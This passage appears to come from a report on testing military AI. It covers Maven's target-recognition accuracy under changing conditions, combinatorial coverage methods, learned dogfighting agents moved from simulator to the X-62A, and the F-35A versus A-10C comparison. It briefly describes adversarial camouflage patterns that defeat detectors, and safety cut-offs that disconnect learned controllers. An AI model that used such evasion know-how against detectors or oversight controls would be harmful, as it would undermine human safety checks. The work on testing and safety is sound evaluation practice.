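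The Maven team collected images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models, after which the scores recovered. But retraining took time, which Manson points out matters most in the opening days of a war. *Point, click, destroy* says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

### What the 60 and 84 per cent figures can support

In the most widely quoted comparison, Maven is about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts 84 per cent. Air Force Times (2026) attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. It adds that Maven's accuracy falls below 30 per cent in adverse conditions, "such as bad weather or poor visibility". This figure is not for snow alone, although Manson separately describes failures in snow.

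"Accuracy" needs a definition when a model searches a landscape, because every empty patch of ground could count as a correct answer. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. Testers therefore prefer to measure recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the model finds, which is the same as a sensor's detection rate. *Precision* is the share of the model's reports that are right. By Kraus's account, more than half of early detections were wrong, so precision was below 50 per cent. The 60 per cent figure might measure precision, recall or some mixture of the two.

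The 84 per cent figure for human analysts is just as hard to interpret without knowing which analysts looked at which images, and for how long. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Speed can matter as much as accuracy, and a score that ignores it would rate a slow detection and a fast one as equal. Shortly before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second.

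Accounts from 2026 describe the Maven Smart System as much more widely used, but its recognition as still uneven. Human analysts still review its labels. In March the Pentagon ordered the system's transfer to its Chief Digital and AI Office. CSIS reports that the platform let about 20 people match the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This means staff handle targets faster, which could happen without any improvement in recognition.

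Manson says that the military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and that officials have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone wants, and a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with one camera. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre over Ukraine long after it was deployed there. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, and an analyst who took ten seconds to dismiss each one would need almost 28 hours.

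### How an average hides the conditions

An overall score is an average across conditions, weighted by how often each one appears in the test. Take an invented model that is 95 per cent accurate in clear desert and 30 per cent accurate in snow:

| Invented mix of images | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% desert, 10% snow | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 | 88.5% |
| 30% desert, 70% snow | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 30 | 49.5% |

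Both rows describe the same model. If the military needs 80 per cent accuracy overall, the model falls short when more than about 23 per cent of the images show snow.

An overall score can't be broken down into accuracy for each condition without knowing what share of the images came from each. Suppose that Maven's 60 per cent was an average of this kind and that it scored exactly 30 per cent in adverse conditions. If a quarter of the images came from those conditions, it scored 70 per cent on the rest. If half did, it scored 90 per cent on the rest. That difference would matter a great deal to a commander planning a summer operation.

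A planner can estimate from weather records how often different natural conditions occur, but an enemy can deliberately create the conditions in which the model does worst. If enemy commanders learn that the model fails on vehicles under netting, they will put netting on as many vehicles as they can, and the model's accuracy will move from the weighted average towards its worst result. An enemy can also design patterns to defeat the model. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier work in which purpose-made patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment significantly reduced detection under realistic viewing conditions.

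Camouflage mainly lowers recall by making the model miss real targets, while decoys lower precision by making it report false ones. Testers should therefore score the two effects separately, and they should let a team playing the enemy adjust its methods after seeing the first results. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because "they are all still camouflaged". He considers it useful for large offensives against targets in the open. His estimate is informal, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their performance.

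### Choosing the conditions to test

Testers begin by listing the factors that could affect recognition and a few settings for each. An invented plan for a vehicle detector might look like this:

| Factor | Settings | What it changes in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, forest, town | Colour and texture of the background |
| Season | Dry, green, snow-covered | Ground, foliage and cover on the vehicle |
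| Sensor | Daylight camera, thermal camera, radar | Almost everything except the vehicle's position |
| Angle | Oblique, steep, overhead | The visible outline |
| Clutter | Empty ground, light traffic, scrapyard | Objects that resemble the target |
| Deception | None, netting, decoys | Whatever the enemy wants it to change |

Six factors with three settings each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At 100 labelled images per combination, the testers would need 72,900 images, and some combinations would be very hard to stage.

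Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of test conditions. It relies on the observation that many failures come from one setting or a few settings together. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, for a total of 135. One test condition, such as a thermal camera looking steeply down on a snow-covered forest with light traffic and no deception, covers 15 of these combinations. Twelve carefully chosen conditions can cover all 135. But a plan built on pairs can miss a failure that occurs only when three settings are combined, such as a thermal camera, snow and netting.

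The same method could have improved the Air Force experiment, which had three factors with two settings each and tried two of the eight combinations. Four conditions would have covered every pair:

- first sensor, oblique view, one missile
- first sensor, overhead view, several missiles
- second sensor, oblique view, several missiles
- second sensor, overhead view, one missile

If accuracy had collapsed only in the two overhead conditions, engineers would have suspected the angle and could have confirmed it by testing the remaining four combinations.

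Civilian researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a paper on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, discusses an earlier finding that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50 per cent in heavy snow. The earlier researchers had pooled datasets from different lidar sensors, so differences between the sensors may have caused part of the drop.

Testers can also use combinations to look for gaps in data that they already have. DataEval's *Coverage*, a guide to a software tool for checking datasets, gives the example of a collection with plenty of cows but only one or two cows on beaches. A check of one factor at a time would probably find nothing wrong. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a measure that counts such gaps:

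coverage = combinations present in the dataset / combinations possible

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) illustrates coverage with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, described by whether they have hair, whether they bear live young, and whether they live in the ocean or the woods. Taking these features two at a time gives 12 possible combinations. The four animals include ten of them, so coverage is 0.83. The dataset has no hairy animal that lays eggs, such as a platypus, and no ocean animal that lays eggs, such as a penguin. Either would be new to a model trained on this dataset, even though the data includes each of its features separately.

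A related measure compares two datasets by calculating what share of the combinations in the intended area of use is missing from the training data. Lanus and Freeman describe a test on images of aircraft in California. A model trained on images from the south of the state lost accuracy in the north, while a model trained on northern images lost none in the south. The northern images covered 10 per cent more of the southern combinations than vice versa. According to Cody (2020), in *Certification in Operational Environments*, there were about 22,000 southern images and only 10,000 northern ones, so the smaller dataset prepared a model better for the other region. When researchers retrained a model with a few images from the new area, choosing images that contained missing combinations also improved accuracy more than choosing the same number at random.

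Researchers can also test which factors belong on the list. In another study that Lanus and Freeman describe, researchers left one combination at a time out of the training data, trained a model from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination. They kept the training set size and model design constant. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall. The camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither, but angle could still have caused the Air Force failure, which involved different targets and sensors.

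Coverage can indicate where a model may fail, but it does not predict the model's accuracy. The early measures record only whether a combination is present, so one snowy image counts as much as a thousand. Researchers are still working on versions that account for frequency. Some of the supporting evidence also comes from easy problems. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, showed that coverage could identify test sets that stress a model, but they used handwritten digits, which are not concealed as military targets can be.

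### From results by condition to an operating envelope

Testers need enough images of each condition to score it separately. If they collect images in the proportions they expect in use, they will have very few from rare conditions. If a system got three out of ten snow images right, its true accuracy in snow could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Testers would do better to set a minimum number of images for each condition and apply the expected proportions when they calculate an average for a particular mission.

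Suppose that a commander requires 85 per cent accuracy and that the testers put a condition inside the envelope only if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches that level. The results for an invented model might be:

| Invented condition | Correct answers | Accuracy | Lower end of interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear desert | 380 of 400 | 95% | 92% | Inside |
| Dusty desert | 348 of 400 | 87% | 83% | Not yet: more images needed |
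| Snow | 120 of 400 | 30% | 26% | Outside |
| Forest | No images | – | – | Outside: untested |

The calculation assumes independent images, so 400 frames from one flight would not qualify. The testers would also repeat the table for precision and recall. The resulting envelope is the set of conditions in which the evidence supports using the model, for example on uncamouflaged vehicles in clear desert with a named daylight camera.

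Operators then need a way to know when they have left the envelope, and they cannot rely on the model's confidence for this. The system normally has data on which sensor is running, where it points, the date and the location. Checking that data against the list of tested conditions would have flagged the second sensor in Simpson's experiment before the model processed any images. For gradual changes, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing recent inputs with the data used to train and test the model. Designers have to plan for this in advance, because the system must record inputs that it may not need for the mission itself.

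### Synthetic images and factors that nobody listed

Some conditions are too rare, dangerous or secret to photograph, so developers increasingly generate artificial images of them. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) started with as few as eight real photographs of each of 15 military vehicles. They used these photographs to adapt an image generator, produced 150 artificial images of each vehicle, and trained a detector on both the real and artificial images. Adding the artificial images raised a standard detection score by up to 8.0 per cent on a test set of 449 real photographs. Controlling the outline and pose of the vehicles in the artificial images raised the score further when there were the fewest real photographs, but not when there were 24 of each vehicle.

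The experiment supports training detectors on synthetic images, and its design is sound because the final test used real photographs. But the researchers gathered those photographs from the web, so the result does not show how well the detector would perform on drone images of concealed vehicles.

Using synthetic images for the test itself is riskier, though it gives testers more control. They can add fog to a scene, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any loss of accuracy to the fog. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends in real ones, but they warn that the conclusions depend on how well the simulation represents reality. For instance, synthetic images tend to have less variety in fine texture than real ones, and models can learn to rely on artefacts of the generator. If the same generator produces both the training and the test images,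 a model could score well by recognising those artefacts.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, synthetic data must share with real data whatever relationships the model uses, but usually nobody knows in advance which ones those will be. For example, *Beyond the Snowflakes* reports that the usual lidar simulations add falling snow but leave out the snow that builds up on vehicles and the ground and changes their shape. A model could pass many such tests and still miss a snow-covered tank. Synthetic tests are therefore most useful for finding failures, since a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Engineers can then confirm the failures with a smaller number of real images.

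Simulation also covers only the factors that somebody thought to include. A planner before 2022 could easily have listed snow but not tanks without turrets. Testers can find some missing factors by examining errors without a theory in mind. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues mapped the missed and incorrect detections of a drone-video system and found that most lay near the edges of the picture (*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, 2024). Most lists of environmental factors would not include position in the frame, but an operator can correct for it by keeping the target near the centre.

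Another safeguard is to keep a whole region's images out of training and test the model on them, because a new place changes many things at once, including some that nobody has identified. If the Maven team had tested its desert models on even a few hundred labelled images from the Philippines before sending them there, it would probably have seen the collapse in accuracy, even if nobody had listed green backgrounds as a factor. A single successful field demonstration does not provide this protection. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model can reach level 7 of 9 on the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity, which requires a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

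Hofmeijer and colleagues suspect that prepared data may never fully match real conditions, because some variation is unpredictable. If so, part of the testing has to continue after deployment. Staff would label a sample of images from the first missions in each new area and score the model against those labels before commanders rely on it there. The sample should include images in which the model detected nothing, because reviewing only its detections would not reveal the targets it missed.

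## A learned fighter pilot moves from the simulator to a real aircraft

Testers can score an image model on a fixed set of pictures, because its answer to one picture does not change the next. When a program flies a fighter, each turn it makes affects what the opponent does, so developers train and test these programs in simulators instead. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved AI pilots from a simulator to a real F-16 in less than three years. Some of what they had learned did not carry over to the aircraft, partly because the precautions that keep a flight test safe also limit what testers can find out from it.

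### Five wins in a simulator

ACE began with a contest. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe it from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and the practice opponents. Eight teams entered programs, called agents, that fought one against one at close range. In the final in August 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

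The agents learned to fight through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The simulator gives the agent the current state of the fight, the agent chooses a control input, and the simulator returns a number called the reward. Over many fights, training adjusts the agent's weights so that it chooses inputs that lead to more reward. Engineers write the scoring rules, which shape the tactics the agent learns, but they do not have to program the manoeuvres.

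Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the scoring in their account of the Lockheed agent. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from its nose. No simulated bullets flew. At a distance of *d* feet,

damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500.

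An untrained agent might never point its nose accurately enough to score, so the Lockheed team added smaller rewards for useful steps, a method called reward shaping. They trained three separate sets of behaviour and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. They rewarded one set for getting behind the opponent, the position fighter pilots prize. They rewarded the other two for pointing at the opponent whichever way it was facing, so those two learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

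A fight ended when one aircraft had taken enough damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after five minutes. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a collision, and the reward for the two shooting behaviours had no term for passing too close. Under those rules, flying straight at the opponent was a sensible tactic.

### Why the contest was a poor comparison

Five straight wins support, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the winning rate is at least about 55 per cent. The result was probably not luck, since the Lockheed agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. But more wins in the same simulator would not have corrected for its conditions.

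The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. The organisers tried to show the same information on the pilot's display, so that the agent would have no data the pilot lacked. But the pilot had to read the display, while the Lockheed agent, for example, took in the numbers directly and issued commands 50 times a second. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast called Heron's aim "superhuman", but cautioned that nobody has perfect information in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020).

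If that information arrived a tenth of a second late, an agent that centred its aim on the reported position could miss. An opponent crossing at 800 feet per second moves 80 feet in that time. At 3,000 feet the scoring cone is only about 105 feet wide, so it reaches about 52 feet to either side of the aim point.

The agent also risked nothing. Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour cover the distance from 3,000 to 500 feet in 1.4 seconds. An agent can issue about 70 commands in that time, but a person has very little time to aim and then avoid a collision. Training rules generally forbid head-on gun attacks for this reason. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the losing agents, notes that fighter pilots do not typically use such attacks or train in virtual reality. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports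 that even Heron's representative said the set-up put the human at a disadvantage.

The trials established that agents could learn close-range manoeuvring within a year. They were a weak test of how the agents compared with human pilots, because one pilot in an unfamiliar headset is a poor baseline.

### How the X-62A made the flights safe

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones next but skipped that step, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls.

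The X-62A already had a safety system that engineers had proven in the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The limits are stricter than the F-16's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all these tests counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

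This arrangement let engineers work quickly. Officials at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said they could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. The school and DARPA made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 4,800 lines each.

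The pace suits development but weakens any claim about reliability. These flights tested a series of versions, and even 21 faultless flights of one unchanged version would support a claim of only about 87 per cent reliability per flight.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team built up to dogfights against a crewed F-16. They started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose encounters. In these, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them 1.1 seconds from meeting if that was the closing speed.

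That was close for a flight test, but the simulated contest had rewarded agents for going closer. Under the contest's damage formula, 84 per cent of the damage in a head-on pass at constant speed comes inside 2,000 feet, so the live dogfights could not test the most rewarding part of the tactic that had won in 2020. Kohler's account also doesn't give the number of wins and losses, so it is evidence about whether the agent flew safely, but not about whether it fought better than a pilot.

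### Why pilots switched the autonomy off

According to Josh Wallin, the ACE team soon found that many of the new behaviours that had excited people in simulation were, in the air, "reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy". Wallin was speaking at the launch of *Safe and Effective*, his report on testing AI and autonomous systems, published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

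However, Kohler reports that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The two accounts are compatible if Wallin was describing earlier flights, before engineers had changed the agents. *Autonomy for the World*, by the developer Shield AI, supports this reading. Pilots on early flights found the agent too aggressive when closing for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed based on the distance to the target, and engineers added the limit to the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved at once. The Air Force's statement also covers only the pilots' switch, so it does not rule out automatic safety trips.

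None of these accounts says how many manoeuvres pilots stopped, so they don't show how common the problem was. They suggest that the agent that fought without interruption in September 2023 flew differently from the agents that first impressed people in simulation, so the earlier simulated scores do not apply to it.

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) concludes that developers should involve operators early and make an agent's choices easier to explain, because new tactics can hinder adoption even if they improve performance. But training an agent until pilots feel comfortable could remove unfamiliar tactics that may be better than what pilots do now, along with the dangerous ones. Engineers need evidence about which kind they are removing, and they may not get it from a flight that ends early.

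### What an interrupted test can show

Suppose that an invented agent attempts an attack 40 times. The safety pilot stops 15 attempts, and the agent succeeds in 22 of the other 25. There are several ways to report the result:

| Treatment of the 15 stopped attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 of 25 | 88% |
| Count them all as failures | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Count them all as successes | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

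The 88 per cent may not be a fair estimate, because a pilot stops the attempts that look most dangerous, not a random selection. These may be the agent's boldest attacks or its worst mistakes. Without further evidence, testers can say only that the agent would have succeeded in between 55 and 92.5 per cent of these attempts. This range does not include the usual allowance for a small sample.

A stopped attempt still shows that the safety pilot could take over in time, and that a trained pilot would not accept the manoeuvre under those conditions. It does not show that the agent would have crashed. Testers should therefore record who or what ended each attempt, which limit was close, and the exact state of both aircraft. They can then restart the simulator from that state and let the agent continue to estimate what would have happened, though the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

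Instead of stopping a dangerous manoeuvre, testers can also make it safe by simulating the other aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a planned flight in which a learned controller would join formation with another aircraft. The other aircraft could be real, a simulator flown by a person on the ground, or a computer model whose position the test aircraft received by radio. An agent can fly straight at a simulated aircraft without any risk of collision. The test aircraft still has its real engine, delays and aerodynamics, though the information it receives about its simulated opponent may be unrealistically free of errors.

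A third option is a gentler safety system. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, argue that abrupt trips can be too restrictive for aircraft that have to work near their limits. Their system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the margin shrinks, it mixes in more of that manoeuvre:

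command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, which gives the pilot full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over. In 14 test scenarios over five X-62A flights, the system kept the aircraft within its altitude, g-force and position limits, even when the pilot tried to exceed them.

A human supplied the commands in those flights, so the flights do not show how a learned agent would behave with the safety system. Blending would let more manoeuvres run to the end, but if λ rose above 0 during a successful attack, testers could not credit the agent alone. They would have to record λ throughout, and the military would have to field the same safety system that it tested.

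### Checking the simulator against the aircraft

Engineers call differences between simulated and real behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap. It is a form of distribution shift and can come from the aircraft model, the sensors, delays in the computers or the behaviour of opponents. Live flights are too few to test an agent in every situation, so testers use them to find out where they can trust the simulator.

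Engineers first fit the aircraft model to flight data. For the X-62A they fitted simple equations at various flight conditions, including time delays, and joined them into one model, according to *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). To check such a model, testers can take a flight that the engineers did not use for fitting, feed its recorded control inputs into the simulator and compare the paths. A common measure of the difference over *n* moments is

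error = √[(1/*n*) Σ (live value − simulated value)²].

The acceptable error depends on what is being decided. An error of 80 feet in the distance between two aircraft matters little if they stay 2,000 feet apart. The same error in sideways position would be too large to judge reliably whether the opponent was inside a cone 105 feet wide.

Replaying recorded inputs tests the aircraft model but not the agent's reactions to it. To test those, the agent has to fly the same situation in the simulator and in the air. The two paths will soon separate, because each small difference changes the agent's next command. Pope and colleagues saw this within the simulator when they ran the same agent on a different type of graphics processor. Its outputs changed by about one part in a million, and over 50 commands a second these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team reduced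 the problem by cutting off the later decimal places of the agent's inputs and commands. Testers should therefore use the computer that the aircraft will carry, because the agent's model file does not fully determine its behaviour.

Comparing the spread of outcomes in simulated and live flights makes more sense than expecting their paths to match. Suppose a simulator predicts a closest approach between 1,800 and 2,600 feet in 95 per cent of runs. If four of ten live flights fall outside that range, the simulator is almost certainly wrong for this manoeuvre, because if it were correct, four or more would fall outside in only about one in a thousand sets of ten flights. If all ten fall inside, testers have some support for using the simulator at similar speeds, heights and angles, but not for a steeper attack or a different opponent.

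A second difficulty is that safety interventions remove live data from the most extreme manoeuvres, where engineers most need to check the simulator. Testers can narrow the gap by approaching the limit in small steps and by using the data from each flight before the intervention. Beyond the last point flown, they have to extrapolate. Aerodynamic equations may support cautious extrapolation of the aircraft's behaviour, but nobody has comparable equations for a learned agent's choices.

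A simulator that matches the real aircraft's aerodynamics may still simulate other parts of the fight inaccurately. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A's tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Developers can prepare agents for some of this by adding noise and varying the simulated aircraft during training, which Pope and colleagues listed as future work. Testers then need real sensor data to check whether the variations were the right ones.

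### Real sensors and more aircraft

The Air Force has since added a real sensor. In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The agent used live data from an infrared pod and locked on to the target itself, a task human operators had handled in the earlier dogfights. This removes one of the contest's main simplifications. The figure of 27 counts only completed intercepts, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. The Air Force is fitting a new radar and plans more elaborate tests in early 2027.

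Agents now fly ordinary F-16s too. DARPA (2026) announced flights of jets fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The follow-on programme will use these jets to study fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. James Valpiani, the general who ran the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war.

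The Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from them. In October 2026, an F-22 directed one in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, several flew in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

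News came on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay. The target was digital, and the test took place in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such a shot can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and receives usable data from it, but not that the missile would hit a real aircraft trying to escape or that the system would correctly identify a friendly one.

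These demonstrations show whether the aircraft can do a task at all. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a large exercise, Emerald Flag, as a better opportunity to test them among crewed aircraft. The need for such tests is growing because the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

### Safety rules when nobody is on board

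CNAS argues that the Pentagon should broaden its test safety policies for uncrewed aircraft. A failure can still cost money and disrupt operations, but the risk to human life is different from that in a crewed aircraft. If the rules reflected this difference, testers could work more efficiently. For instance, they could let an agent finish a manoeuvre that an onboard safety pilot would have stopped, and see whether it succeeds.

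The argument is strong for flights over an empty range against a simulated opponent. It is weaker elsewhere, because an empty cockpit protects nobody on the ground or in another aircraft. A rough estimate of the expected number of people hit on the ground in one flight is

chance of a crash × area hit by wreckage × people per unit area.

A hypothetical drone has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and its wreckage would cover 0.01 square kilometres. Over a range with one person per 100 square kilometres, the expected number of people hit is 0.000001. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, it is 0.1. A reliable system for keeping this drone inside the range would improve safety far more than a gentler style of flying.

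The price of a drone also limits how far officials can relax the rules. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, losing an expensive one can count as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. To allow riskier tests, officials would have to openly accept that they might lose the drone, or use a cheaper aircraft for the riskiest flights.

Testing an uncrewed aircraft can still put people and other aircraft at risk. In July 2023 learned agents flew the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, over Florida. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a hazard analysis that the test team carried out beforehand, which assumed that the agent could do anything at any time. The people in the test included a chase pilot, and the team had to keep the drone clear of other aircraft. The drone had limits on its commands and an automatic cut-off, the agent had its own cut-off, and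 a remote pilot could disable the agent.

The analysis found gaps in this protection. The command limits capped the size of each command but did not block dangerous combinations of commands or a series that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control. The team could close some gaps with stricter test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call that approach heavy-handed and recommend doing the analysis during design.

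The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers systems that act physically on their own, similarly warns that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its recommended methods include hazard analysis, mixed live and simulated tests, and safety systems that monitor the aircraft in flight. The department's separate guidebook on AI models leaves out reinforcement learning.

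Safety rules could therefore depend on who is at risk in each test. Testers might accept the loss of a cheap drone over an empty range, while keeping strict limits near its boundary and around crewed aircraft. This would have been difficult with the XQ-58A because the team could not easily change the altitude and speed limits of its automatic cut-off, so they could not set tighter limits for a cautious first flight and relax them later. They also could not check that the cut-off worked without flying the aircraft to the real limits.

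## Comparing a new system with what it replaces: the F-35 and Air Force planning software

In the simulated dogfights of 2020, a learned agent won five times against a single pilot wearing an unfamiliar headset, which made the wins hard to interpret. Comparisons can also be hard to interpret when neither side uses AI. The Pentagon compared two crewed aircraft in 2018 and 2019 on orders from Congress, and it took more than four years and a lawsuit to make even part of the results public.

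### The F-35A against the A-10C

The A-10C is a slow, armoured jet with a large cannon, built to attack enemy forces close to friendly troops. The US Air Force wanted to retire it and give its work to the F-35A, a fast stealth fighter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Preserve A-10, Call for Study on F-35 CAS*, the 2017 defence authorisation act made the Air Force keep at least 171 A-10s and told DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, to report on how the two aircraft compared. Under the House version, summarised on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the Air Force could not make significant cuts to the staff of A-10 squadrons until Congress had received the results of the comparison test.

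The test covered three missions. In close air support, pilots attack enemy forces near friendly troops. In airborne forward air control, a pilot finds targets and directs other aircraft to them. In combat search and rescue, pilots locate and protect a downed crew until help arrives. The War Zone's *A-10 Vs F-35 Close Air Support Flyoff Report Finally Emerges* lists two critical measures for each mission, and all six are times, such as the time taken to engage a target or recover a survivor. These times measure how quickly a crew works, but testers need other evidence to tell whether the crew would have hit the right target.

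F-35s and A-10s flew 69 sorties between April 2018 and March 2019. Planners intended to fly them in matched pairs, one by each aircraft under conditions as similar as possible, so that an easier target or better weather would not account for a difference in results. But the team departed from the approved plan and left some sorties unpaired. A-10s flew more sorties than F-35s in two of the three missions. DOT&E still judged the data sufficient for its conclusions.

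Several other choices affected the comparison, and they did not all favour the same aircraft:

| Feature of the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| No dense, modern air defences | Helped the A-10C, which was never meant to face them |
| Targets in open desert | Helped the F-35A, whose pilots search from higher up |
| Voice radio almost throughout | Slowed the A-10C, whose pilots could not use their digital links |
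| F-35A pilots with experience of these missions in other aircraft | Made the F-35A look better than it would with typical pilots |
| No manoeuvring ground troops | Removed the task of telling friend from enemy for both |

The choice of pilots shows how a baseline depends on the question. F-35A pilots had no training requirement for air control or rescue, so whenever they could, the testers used pilots who had qualified in other aircraft, often the A-10. This was a sensible way to find out what the F-35A could do with skilled pilots, but a poor way to predict the support ground troops would get if the Air Force retired the A-10 and kept training F-35A pilots as before. *F-35 and A-10 Close Air Support Flyoff Report*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites training documents with no requirement for any of the three missions in 2023 or 2024. POGO is a watchdog group that had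 lobbied for the test and wants to keep the A-10.

POGO's most serious objection is the lack of ground troops. According to Defense One (2023), DOT&E accepted that troops would have made the test more realistic but wrote that their absence did not "invalidate the conclusions". Crews can find and engage a mock target without soldiers nearby, so the recorded times are still useful. But the test could not estimate how often either aircraft would have hit its own side. Crews also used simulated weapons on all but one day, and officials scored attacks from cockpit video and participants' reports.

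### What the redacted report shows

Officials blacked out the first point of the executive summary, where an overall verdict would probably appear. POGO argues that the Pentagon would have published that point if the F-35A had clearly won. This is plausible, but it is an inference from redacted text.

In the text that remains, DOT&E found that the F-35A could carry out all three missions against low and medium threats. The A-10C's usual load allowed more attacks, so the Air Force would apparently need more F-35A sorties to strike the same number of targets in undefended airspace. In defended airspace, the number would depend on how commanders planned to suppress the defences. F-35As often attacked those defences as well as their targets. A-10C pilots reported a significantly lower workload than F-35A pilots when directing other aircraft.

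A-10C pilots also seem to have generated more precise target coordinates. POGO treats this as bombing accuracy, but crews dropped hardly any weapons. DOT&E thought the difference might be partly because A-10Cs tended to fly closer, but it could not check because the team had not recorded the distance to the target.

The comparison was useful even without a public winner. DOT&E recommended better digital communications for the F-35A, repairs to its inaccurate gun and new training for its pilots. Pilots of both aircraft suggested flying them together on rescue missions, an option that could easily have been missed in a contest to choose one of them.

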